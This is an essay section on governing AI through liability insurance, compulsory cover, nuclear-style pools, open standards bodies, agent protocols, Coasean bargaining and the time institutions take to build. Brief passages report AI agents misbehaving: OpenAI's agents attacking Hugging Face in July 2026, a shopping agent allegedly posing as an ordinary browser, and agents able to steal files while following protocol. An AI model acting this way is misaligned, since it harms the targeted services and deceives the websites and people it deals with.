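Insurers sometimes pay for safety work that no single customer would fund. Trout (2026) uses fire insurance to explain why in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but isn't rewarded for protecting them, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house. Similarly, an insurer that covered several frontier developers would gain from safety research that all of them could use. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance.

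But insurance, like membership of Responsible Care, can make companies less careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent it more than make up for this moral hazard. Cyber insurance is a discouraging example. According to research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that CSIS describes, cyber insurers competed on price, asked for little security and routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have encouraged more attacks. Trout replies that these insurers have recently improved, for example by scanning customers' systems continuously.

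### The law behind the premium

Liability insurers pay what their customers legally owe, which may be much less than the harm their customers cause. Trout notes that after some cyberattacks, insurers provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. This reduced the risk of a lawsuit but left the company less able to prevent the next attack.

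Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* says that under current American law, AI developers are liable only if they skip well-established precautions that the victim can prove would have prevented the harm. A new technology has few well-established precautions, so a developer might cause a serious accident and owe nothing. The developer would then have little reason to buy insurance, and an insurer would have little reason to inspect it.

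A legislature can make AI developers pay for certain harms even if they were careful, which is called strict liability. American states did something similar in the 1910s, when they made employers compensate injured workers. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though other changes in factories may explain part of the decline.

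Private contracts can also create demand for insurance, because many businesses refuse to buy from uninsured suppliers. But a contract protects the customer who signs it, and people outside the contract may need protection more. Large developers can use contracts to limit their liability. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard terms generally cap its liability to a business customer at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months.

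The most direct method is to make insurance compulsory. Massachusetts did this for car owners in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. Drivers and AI developers can both easily cause more damage than they can afford to pay for.

### Harm larger than the company

Suppose a developer worth $1 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. But the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is at most $1 million a year. Victims and taxpayers bear the other $99 million. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it can't pay the full damages a court could order.

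Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and halves the risk. It prevents $50 million of expected damage a year but saves the developer only $500,000, so a developer that cares only about profit won't buy it. Stricter liability would not change this decision if the developer already expected to lose everything in a catastrophe.

Compulsory insurance can give the developer a financial reason to adopt the safeguard. If the law requires $20 billion of cover, the insurer's expected payout is $20 million a year, and it has to charge at least that much to break even. The $5 million safeguard would halve the expected payout, so the insurer could cut the premium by $10 million and the developer would save money overall. However, the insurer has to be able to tell that the safeguard works. If it charges careful and careless developers the same premium, the safeguard again saves the developer almost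 nothing.

Even with $20 billion from the insurer and $1 billion from the developer, $79 billion of the damage would remain unpaid. The developer would still reject some worthwhile safeguards. For example, a safeguard that cost $30 million a year and halved the risk would be worth $50 million to society but only about $10 million to the developer. An insurer with only $5 billion would itself be judgment-proof, so a public authority has to check that insurers can pay.

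The leading developers are worth far more than $1 billion. But much of that value consists of future profits that investors might no longer expect after a catastrophe. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, more than sixteen times Anthropic's June valuation.

### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

The United States has dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The act combines compulsory private insurance, a fund that reactor owners pay into only after a large accident, and a cap on the industry's liability. The table shows the amounts reported in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

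| Source of money | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers, in return for yearly premiums | $500 million |
| Industry pool | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% on the industry pool | The same owners | About $750 million |
| Anything above the limit of about $16.3 billion | Nobody automatically; Congress decides | Not fixed |

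Private insurers sell liability cover to reactor owners through a joint pool called American Nuclear Insurers. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. But the arrangement depends on state authority. Reactor owners have to take part to keep their licences. They lose most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, and only a statute could limit what they owe to people with whom they have no contract.

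The industry pool gives every owner a financial stake in the safety of every other reactor. A company with ten reactors could owe $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant. But an owner pays no more into the pool for its own accident than for anyone else's, which weakens its incentive to be careful. The rest of the incentive has to come from the threat of losing an expensive plant or the licence to run it.

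The private insurance has worked well on a small scale. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No American accident has yet required money from the industry pool. The pool would pay out slowly because owners have to contribute at most $24.7 million per reactor per year. Collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

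Critics call the limit a subsidy because it protects owners from the full cost of the worst accidents. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. Supporters answer that the act guarantees victims a source of compensation that ordinary lawsuits might not provide. Both sides are right, and a legislature that copied the act for AI would have to decide how much of the risk to leave with the public.

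Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends a similar system for AI. Developers of frontier models would have to carry insurance and would be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a limit. They alone would be liable, so victims would not have to work out which of several companies was at fault.

### The AI insurance market in 2025 and 2026

Several specialist insurers now sell policies for AI, though the market is small. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, with limits of up to $50 million. Armilla AI covers up to $25 million in losses from hallucinations and other errors. AIUC offers up to $50 million, but only to companies that meet its own safety standard, AIUC-1. Outside testers check compliance every quarter. AIUC therefore already does much of what an IVO would do, but without a public licence.

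Frontier developers need far more cover than this. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, and Anthropic had already agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for the settlement. The head of one AI insurer says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it (Hindustan Times, *AI runs into its next big obstacle*). Anthropic warned in its prospectus that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be unable to cover a catastrophe (quoted in National Law Review, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*).

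Established insurers have prepared to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley are among those that asked American regulators for permission, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest applies to claims for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

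An insurer can file an exclusion without using it. AIG says it adopts the industry's standard forms automatically and has no current plans to apply this exclusion. Most existing policies don't mention AI, so nobody can be sure what they cover until a court decides. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that exclusions would increase disputes and that it would advise clients to look for cover elsewhere. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect a separate market for AI insurance to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. The cyber insurance market took about twenty years to mature.

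Insurers may also strengthen the White House Accord. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, suggested that if a company's staff reported a safety problem under the Accord, an insurer might later use the report to deny directors cover against personal liability. This would give directors a reason to fix the problem, but also to discourage staff from writing it down.

### Replacing auditors with insurers

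Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposed replacing IVOs with compulsory liability insurance for frontier developers in an AI Frontiers piece that the Institute for Law and AI republished. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers are solvent.

Insurers then assess developers, either with their own experts or by hiring an evaluator, and write safety rules into their policies. Each policy lasts a year and covers everything the developer does. A new frontier training run, a release of model weights or an unexpected capability triggers a fresh assessment. Insurers must disclose their assessments and are liable for false ones. Developers get no legal immunity.

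Weil argues that government would need no AI expertise to oversee this market. That seems too optimistic, because officials would still have to decide whether a developer needs $200 million of cover or $20 billion, and the answer depends on how dangerous its models are.

Developers would also still choose their insurers, so an insurer could underprice risk to win customers. Weil expects such an insurer to lose money on claims, but for rare disasters the losses may come too late. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 0.5% a year and an insurer charges as if it were 0.1%. It would have a 95% chance of going ten years without a claim, and in that time it could take most of the market from more careful insurers.

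Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. A mutual wouldn't have to compete on price, and it would benefit from safety research at every member company. But its owners would be the developers it was supposed to restrain, so it would need rules to stop a few of them from controlling it. Trout would also bar developers from meeting the requirement through captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent companies, because a captive would provide no independent check on the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives.

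### Pricing without past losses

Insurers normally set premiums from records of past losses, but few useful records exist for AI. The amounts at stake vary widely, even for similar errors. A chatbot's false statement cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while Google faces a $110 million defamation claim over its AI search summaries.

Weil answers that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a history of accidents. Insurers can charge more when they are unsure of a risk, which rewards developers for making their systems easier to assess. The nuclear record gives Weil's argument some support. Trout writes that insurers in the 1970s expected about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000.

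AI may be easier to study than reactors were, because testers can attack a model thousands of times without harming anyone. But AI changes faster, so insurers may have to judge a new model before they understand the last one, whereas nuclear insurers could learn from decades of similar reactors. Developers also restrict access to some of their most dangerous models, so insurers can't test them properly.

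Even a crude insurance premium based on computing power would make developers pay for some of the risk they create. It would encourage them to build fewer large models, but not to make each one safer. Government could help insurers set better premiums by requiring developers to report accidents. Illinois now requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

### Losses that happen together

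Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. On average ten of them suffer a loss, which costs the insurer $100 million. If the losses are independent, $200 million will cover the claims in more than 99 years out of 100. But if all 1,000 companies use the same AI model and fail together, the insurer faces a 1% chance of losing $10 billion. The average loss is the same, but the insurer needs fifty times as much money in reserve.

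Weil's plan avoids part of this problem because it insures a few developers rather than thousands of their customers. But a single faulty model could still produce thousands of claims against one developer, and there are too few developers for insurers to spread the risk.

One remedy is to make developers share the cost of each other's catastrophes, as reactor owners do. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that this would encourage them to monitor each other and cooperate on safety. But an AI pool might have six developers, compared with 95 reactors in the nuclear pool. To raise $15 billion, each developer would have to pay $2.5 billion, which a smaller one might not have. A disaster might also ruin several developers at once if it led investors to abandon the whole industry.

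### Harms that nobody could pay for

Weil accepts that no private insurer could cover a disaster as expensive as COVID-19. He limits compulsory insurance to losses that private capital can pay for, but argues that it would reduce larger risks too. For example, better containment that prevents a $100 million cyberattack might also prevent a catastrophic one. His argument is plausible for accidents like the attack on Hugging Face. It's less convincing for a safeguard that only stops people from using a model to make biological weapons, which might prevent few of the smaller losses that insurers pay for.

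He would also have courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a developer narrowly avoids a catastrophe. Suppose near misses are 100 times as common as catastrophes, so the $1 billion developer has a 10% chance of one each year. A court could make it bear the full $100 million of expected annual damage by awarding $1 billion for each near miss. That would take everything the developer owns, so if near misses were any rarer, the necessary award would exceed its assets and the original problem would return. Courts would also have to find out about near misses, which developers have a strong incentive to hide.

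A government could charge AI developers for the risk of a disaster before one happens. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory public insurance programme in which developers pay a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power it uses. The fee could discourage dangerous training even if the programme could never pay for the worst disaster. Participation would have to be compulsory because a developer gains little from insuring against damages it could never pay.

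Governments can also help pay compensation. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, Congress agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism, up to a total of $100 billion a year. But a government that promises to pay for AI disasters may encourage developers to take more risks unless it charges them for the promise. Compensation would be useless after a disaster that killed millions of people or destroyed the courts, so a government that wanted to prevent such a disaster would have to restrict the most dangerous models in advance.

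## Open standards and decentralised networks

Open technical standards are voluntary, yet billions of devices follow the internet's standards every day. The people who write such standards cannot ban a dangerous model, as a government can, or refuse to cover a careless developer, as an insurer can.

### How a standard without an owner works

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's core standards. It has no headquarters or formal membership (Mueller and Yoo, 2025, *Taking Standards Seriously*). Anyone may join the debate on its public mailing lists and at its three meetings a year.

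The IETF has no list of members, so it can't sensibly count votes. Its working groups instead need "rough consensus", which means the chairs think the group has dealt with the serious objections, even if some people still disagree. The IETF also wants "running code", working software that shows a design can do its job.

The IETF's approach beat a more official one. In the 1980s the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), supported by many governments, planned a complete set of network standards in advance. Mueller and Yoo blame the failure of these standards on designs that were too complicated and untested. Engineers preferred the IETF's simpler protocols, which already worked.

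People who dislike a standards body can leave it. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, grew tired of what he called "endless philosophical rat holes" at the IETF and helped found a separate consortium for web standards. In open-source software, unhappy developers can also copy a project's code and start their own version. Both options put pressure on the people in charge, but a breakaway group gains little if nobody follows it.

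### HTTP/2 from draft to use

Browsers fetch web pages using the Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP). The version from the 1990s was slow for modern pages because, in practice, a browser could fetch only one file at a time over each connection. In 2009 Google announced a faster alternative called SPDY. Google could test it without anyone's permission because the company controlled both the Chrome browser and some very popular websites.

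In 2012 an IETF working group asked for proposals for a new version of HTTP. It received three, including one from Microsoft, and chose another, SPDY, as its starting point. The group published its first draft that November and revised it 17 times while companies checked that their software worked together. It did not need the consent of Poul-Henning Kamp, who wrote widely used web software and complained that the result was needlessly complex.

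Some participants in the IETF group that developed HTTP/2 wanted it to require encryption. The group couldn't agree, so it made encryption optional. But the main browser makers supported HTTP/2 only over encrypted connections, so these few companies in effect required encryption for any website that wanted the faster protocol.

The IETF published the standard in May 2015. By 2021 about half of the ten million most popular websites used it. The others still worked, because browsers fell back to the old version.

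### Railway time and railway couplers

HTTP/2 was mainly a coordination problem. Railway companies faced both coordination problems and problems in which someone gained by deviating, so their history can be used to test whether voluntary standards fail in the second case.

In the early 1880s North American railways ran on about 50 different local times. On 18 November 1883 they switched to a few time zones, following a plan from their General Time Convention. No law required the change, and Congress did not put the zones into federal law until 1918. Detroit resisted the change until 1905, but this mostly inconvenienced people who dealt with the city.

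Standard couplers were harder to establish. Railway workers joined cars by standing between them and guiding a metal link into place, and they often lost fingers and were sometimes killed. In 1887 a trade association chose a standard automatic coupler, but the railways adopted it slowly. A railway that bought the new couplers paid the full cost, while its workers and other railways received much of the benefit. In 1893 Congress made automatic couplers compulsory. The comparison is imperfect because a coupler costs more than resetting a clock, but it supports the claim.

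The IETF has had a similar failure. Attackers often overwhelm websites with traffic that carries forged return addresses. Since 1998 the IETF has advised networks to block such traffic before it leaves, but researchers still find many that don't. A network that blocks it pays for a filter that mostly protects other networks.

Email is an exception. Standards for proving who sent a message had existed for years, but many senders ignored them. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use them, and Google later reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users had fallen by 65%. Google benefited from enforcing the rule because less spam makes Gmail more attractive. So an open standard can overcome free riding when a powerful company benefits from enforcing it and can exclude those who don't comply.

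### ICANN after its government contract

A web address should lead to the same place everywhere, so someone has to maintain the master list of names. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in California, did this under a contract with the US Commerce Department that expired on 1 October 2016. The list kept working afterwards because every network still gained by using the same list as the others. Anyone can publish a rival list, but most people's computers won't use it.

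ICANN can also punish the companies that sell domain names. Under their contracts with ICANN, companies that break its rules can lose the right to sell domains. Mueller and Yoo note complaints that these companies have too much influence over ICANN. Governments can only advise ICANN, through a committee. In 2022 ICANN refused Ukraine's request to disable Russia's domains, saying it had to remain neutral.

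ICANN still depends on ordinary law. Courts enforce its contracts, and California's attorney general supervises it as a charity. In 2020 the attorney general urged ICANN to block the sale of the .org registry to a private equity firm, and ICANN blocked it about two weeks later.

### Protocols for AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a flight, now need their own standards. The table lists four arrangements that already partly exist.

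| Arrangement | Who runs it | What happens to those who ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols for connecting agents | Project maintainers, under a non-profit foundation | They have to build their own connections |
| Agent identification | Nobody yet; several groups are drafting standards | Websites may block their agents |
| Content provenance marks | An industry consortium, C2PA | Viewers can't check where their content came from |
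| AI Incident Database | A non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative | Nothing, unless a law requires them to report |

Agent protocols have spread fastest. Connecting ten AI applications to 1,000 tools one pair at a time would take 10,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs only one, or 1,010 in total. Anthropic released such a protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024 and gave it a year later to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) counted more than 10,000 published MCP servers, the programs that connect tools to AI, and said that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported the protocol. These are the foundation's own figures, and a published server may have few users.

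The Agentic AI Foundation had 305 members by October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). It hosts A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, which Google donated to the Linux Foundation (InfoQ, 2025). Huawei joined the Agentic AI Foundation in February and the US Army joined in May, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026). The American and Chinese governments have not announced any joint limits on AI development, but organisations from both countries can share a protocol because neither side has to give anything up.

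MCP is less democratic than its openness suggests. ITmedia's *MCPが最新ロードマップを発表* (2026) reports that MCP's core maintainers chose five priorities in August and will favour proposals that fit them. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* reports that the July version broke compatibility with earlier ones. Developers who object can keep using the old version, but may lose compatibility as others adopt the new one.

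Following MCP doesn't make an agent safe, because an agent can use the protocol correctly while stealing files.

### Agent identities, provenance marks and incident reports

A website that could identify AI agents could refuse dangerous ones or complain to their owners. MCP's login system was designed for a person to approve access in a browser, but many agents now work alone or delegate tasks to other agents. ITmedia reports that MCP's maintainers plan to work with IETF groups on identities for agents. GoDaddy wants each identity tied to a real organisation. It may be right, but it also sells domain names and would profit if agents needed them.

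Honest companies will probably adopt such identities if websites grant access in return. But a company that expects its agent to be blocked does better by disguising it as a person. In November 2025 Amazon thought it needed a court to stop what it saw as this kind of disguise. It sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent had posed as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity called the lawsuit bullying.

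C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, tackles a related problem with images, video and sound. A camera or AI image generator attaches a signed record of how it made the file, and editing software can add later changes to the record. Anyone who alters the file without updating the record breaks the signature. Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the standard, and some cameras and phones attach the records automatically.

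But a forger can remove the record by taking a screenshot, and a missing record proves little because so many genuine images lack one. The records help a newspaper show that its photograph is real much more than they help a reader recognise a fake. A 2025 California law gives the standard some legal backing. From January 2027, it requires large online platforms to show these records to users and bars the platforms from knowingly removing them.

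The people with the most useful information for an incident database have a reason to withhold it. The AI Incident Database, which started in 2020, lets anyone submit a report and had passed 1,000 incidents by 2025. Most reports rely on news stories, so it misses accidents that developers keep quiet. Engineers can agree on a common format for reports, but getting a company to report its own failure may require a legal duty or some protection from punishment. American pilots, for example, have reported safety problems to a NASA database since 1976, partly because the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly.

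### Mueller and Yoo's case for standards

Mueller and Yoo think voluntary standards are the most promising way to govern AI. They admit that standards are imperfect, but compare them with actual regulators rather than ideal ones. Officials learn about new techniques late and must compete for experts with companies that pay some new AI PhDs up to $800,000 a year. European lawmakers spent over a year designing rules for single-purpose AI systems, then had to revise them when ChatGPT became popular. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly matched leading models with far less computing, although analysts dispute how much less.

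These are good reasons for lawmakers to keep technical details out of statutes, but weaker reasons to make compliance voluntary, because a legislature can require a result and let a standards body work out the details. The European Union has asked its standards bodies to do this for its AI Act. Standards bodies can also be slow. HTTP/2 took two and a half years from first draft to publication, even though Google already had working software.

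Mueller and Yoo concede that some standards, such as those against biased algorithms, cost companies money without an immediate benefit. They expect companies to comply anyway for fear of lawsuits, new regulation and bad publicity. The first two pressures come from the state. The threat of regulation works only if companies believe it, and President Trump described his accord with AI companies as "self-policing".

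They take industry capture seriously too. Under the usual definition of consensus, a body could approve a standard over the objections of civil society groups that made up 15% of its participants, provided it had genuinely considered those objections. Requiring consensus within each group of participants would prevent this. They also criticise ISO for giving independent experts no formal way to take part directly and for charging 199 Swiss francs for its main AI management standard.

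The case for open standards is convincing for file formats, test methods and reporting procedures. It is much weaker for a standard that bans releasing models that help people make biological weapons, because the developer it is most important to stop is also the one most likely to reject it.

### Agents that bargain over harms

Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, hopes that AI agents will let people settle many disputes without a regulator. He works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and its neighbours could reach a private deal if bargaining were cheap. Finding everyone affected and negotiating with them usually costs more than the deal is worth, but AI agents could do both in seconds.

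Suppose a delivery driver wants to use a residential street, and avoiding it would cost $6. If 40 households would each accept 10 cents for the fumes, the driver pays $4 and uses the street. If one of them has an asthmatic child and wants $5 instead, the total rises to $8.90 and the driver goes around. Under a ban or unrestricted access, the outcome would be the same in both cases.

*The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter, also predicts that agents will greatly reduce transaction costs, but says much depends on whether they work across platforms or only within one. Open protocols would therefore help Krier's plan. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for Britain's public research agency ARIA, describes a similar future, so the idea has attracted some official interest.

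People may still be dishonest when communication is easy. Krier imagines a developer that needs every homeowner's consent for an ugly building. The homeowners' agents privately submit the lowest payment each would accept, and everyone gets the same price. He claims that homeowners wouldn't gain by exaggerating. But if everyone must consent, the common price must at least match the highest demand. Suppose ten homeowners would each accept $5,000 and the developer would pay up to $10,000 each. One who demands $8,000 raises everyone's payment to $8,000, including her own. She risks losing the deal only if she demands more than $10,000, a limit that her agent might guess.

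Krier proposes that people who make extreme demands pay a fee based on the value they claim, and that people who block a project compensate those who lose out. Members of a voluntary club could agree to such charges, but imposing them on everyone else would require state authority.

He is open about the other ways his plan relies on the state:

- **Property rights:** the law must say whether residents have a right to clean air or trucks have a right to pass, because this decides who pays whom.
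- **Courts:** a judge must be able to make the truck's owner pay if it breaks the agreement.
- **Police:** someone planning to release a pathogen isn't looking for a deal, so the state has to stop them by force.

A commenter on Krier's essay at the Cosmos Institute worries that rich people would have better agents and could cheat everyone else. Krier suggests publicly funded agents for the poor and equal votes on community decisions. Those safeguards seem necessary, but they would make the system more dependent on government. The system probably suits disputes over noise, traffic and parking, where a failed deal does little harm.

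### Defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather make attacks fail than persuade attackers to stop. *d/acc* (2025), his essay on "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", proposes speeding up technology that protects people without giving anyone more power over them. Examples include air filters, cheap virus tests, open-source vaccines and software that is very hard to hack.

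A major advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require everyone's consent. An air filter removes a virus whether or not the person who released it signed an agreement. Defence can also work when many people do nothing. Suppose each person infected with a new virus would normally infect three others. If cleaner air halves that to 1.5, and masks and staying at home cut it by another 40%, each case leads to an average of 0.9 new cases and the outbreak shrinks.

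Someone has to pay for the filters and vaccines, but people who don't contribute will benefit too. Buterin has worked on quadratic funding, which adds up the square roots of people's contributions to a project and squares the total. If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives $10,000, but if one person gives $100, it receives only $100. The formula gives more to projects with wide support, but the extra $9,900 has to come from donors or taxes.

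Time is the more serious problem. Buterin found one criticism of his earlier work especially compelling, that superintelligent AI may arrive within a few years, before the world has built its defences. In that case he would first use legal liability, which relies on courts. He suggests that the AI's users, suppliers and developers could be liable, along with the owners of hacked equipment that causes harm. Making owners liable would encourage companies everywhere to secure their systems, though it seems harsh on a small hospital that a superhuman hacker broke into.

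If liability wasn't enough, Buterin would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so a government could not exempt its own military as easily as it could under an ordinary safety law. Chip companies would have little reason to add this control voluntarily, so governments would have to require it, inspect the factories and punish anyone who sold chips without it.

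## How long institutions take to build, and whether that is too long

Governments would have to set up Buterin's emergency brake on AI chips well before they needed it. Treaties, levies and licensing schemes need similar preparation, and governments may run out of time for it if AI advances quickly.

### The timing argument

A rapid transition is a period in which AI capabilities change society greatly within months or a few years. Part of it may be decisive, in the sense that nobody could easily undo what happened then. One country might gain lasting control of the most capable systems, for example. The argument for hurrying goes like this:

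1. State institutions take years to build.
2. The decisive stage of a rapid transition may last only months.
3. An institution that is finished after that stage cannot do its work.
4. States must therefore begin before the need is evident, or others will fill the gap.

If a state waits until the decisive stage of the transition begins to start building an institution, it will finish in time only if the build time is shorter than the stage. With a build time of four years and a stage of eight months, it fails whether the stage begins in 2028 or 2048. The date matters a great deal for a state that starts today, because it can also use the time before the stage begins.

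The third premise is true of only some functions. Nobody can recall model weights once thousands of people have copied them, so a ban on releasing them is useless if it comes late. A treaty is nearly as useless once one country is too far ahead for the others to retaliate. But a dividend that starts three years late still pays people, and a legislature can tax fortunes that companies have already made, provided it still has the power to collect.

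### Build times on the record

The table's nuclear dates come from the IAEA's *History* and the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. The chemical weapons dates come from the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance*, and the European dates from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

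| Institution | First formal proposal | Able to work | Build time |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | December 1953 | July 1957 | 3 years 8 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | March 1970 | 11 years 5 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 (start of talks) | April 1997 | About 17 years |
| EU AI Act: enforcement against general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
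| EU AI Act: rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Illinois's audits of frontier developers | Before the governor's signature in 2026 | 2028 | Over a year from signature alone |

These records support the first premise, but the exact figures depend on the start and end dates chosen. The IAEA legally existed from July 1957 but had no general system of safeguards until 1961. The United Nations had already created a commission to control atomic energy in January 1946, but its plans came to nothing, so President Eisenhower's 1953 speech was a second attempt. The table dates the non-proliferation treaty from an Irish resolution at the United Nations. Starting with the first American draft, in August 1965, would cut the build time to 4 years 7 months. China and France, two of the five recognised nuclear powers, did not join the treaty until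 1992.

The table also leaves out institutions that nobody finished. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in September 1996 and still had no legal force thirty years later, because the United States, China and several other countries whose consent it needs had not ratified it. Anyone who proposes an AI treaty should expect a longer wait than the successful cases suggest.

Legislators chose part of the European delay. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Council, which represents national governments, gave its final approval 37 months later. The Commission's AI Office had to wait another 26 months before it could investigate or fine developers of general-purpose models. By then, the developers' obligations had already applied for a year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Legislators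 could have cut most of those 26 months, but officials and companies would have had less time to prepare. The EU later added to the delay by postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

The history of the Act also shows a drawback of starting early. Lawmakers had to revise the bill because of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, six days before the Council settled its first position. Chesterman traces this problem of timing to David Collingridge, who wrote in 1980 that a technology is easier to control early on, when its risks are hard to know, than later, when they are clearer. Chesterman gives examples of acting too early, including an American moratorium on stem-cell research in 2001, and of acting too late, including two decades of inaction on social media.

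The AI Office's powers also began a few weeks too late for its first emergency, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Since 2 August, the office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some of the requests concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

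*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. An agency still has to collect facts and decide what to do about them after it gets its powers, so ending the count on the day it gets them understates its build time.

### Governments in an emergency

Governments sometimes act much faster.

| Case | Start | Result | Time | What existed already |
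|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute (AI Security Institute since 2025) | Announcement of a taskforce, April 2023 | Launch of the institute, November 2023 | About 6 months | A ministry with money to spend |
| US bank rescue | Treasury's proposal, 20 September 2008 | First share purchases, 28 October 2008 | 38 days | The Treasury and its ability to borrow |
| US pandemic payments | President's signature, 27 March 2020 | First bank deposits, about 11 April 2020 | 15 days | Tax records |
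| US vaccine programme | Announcement, 15 May 2020 | First emergency authorisation, 11 December 2020 | 7 months | Emergency approval powers and decades of research |
| Suspension of two Anthropic models | Government letter, 12 June 2026 | Models offline that night | Under 7 hours | Export control law |

The British institute is the closest of these to a new AI institution. The government gave its taskforce an initial £100 million and recruited researchers from universities and AI companies. The institute published its first model test results in May 2024, about 13 months after the taskforce was announced. But Parliament gave it no power to demand access to models, so it tests only what developers agree to show it. It was quick to build partly because it did not wait for Parliament to grant that power, which is the step that takes legislatures longest.

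The bank rescue did need a new law. In a three-page first draft, the Treasury asked for $700 billion. The House of Representatives rejected the bill on 29 September, share prices fell sharply, and Congress passed a longer version four days later. The Treasury had asked for the money to buy bad mortgage assets, but the law was broad enough to let it buy shares in banks instead. Congress acted quickly by giving officials wide discretion, and many voters never forgave it for doing so.

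The tax agency was able to send about 159 million pandemic payments by early June 2020 largely because it already had most recipients' bank details or addresses. People too poor to file tax returns often waited longer, although they needed the money most. A dividend funded by AI could use the same system, but the same people would often wait longer again.

The vaccine programme paid for doses before anyone knew whether they would work, so companies could build factories during the trials instead of afterwards. Regulators then used an emergency power that Congress had created years earlier. The early funding accounted for some of the speed, but the vaccines also relied on decades-old research.

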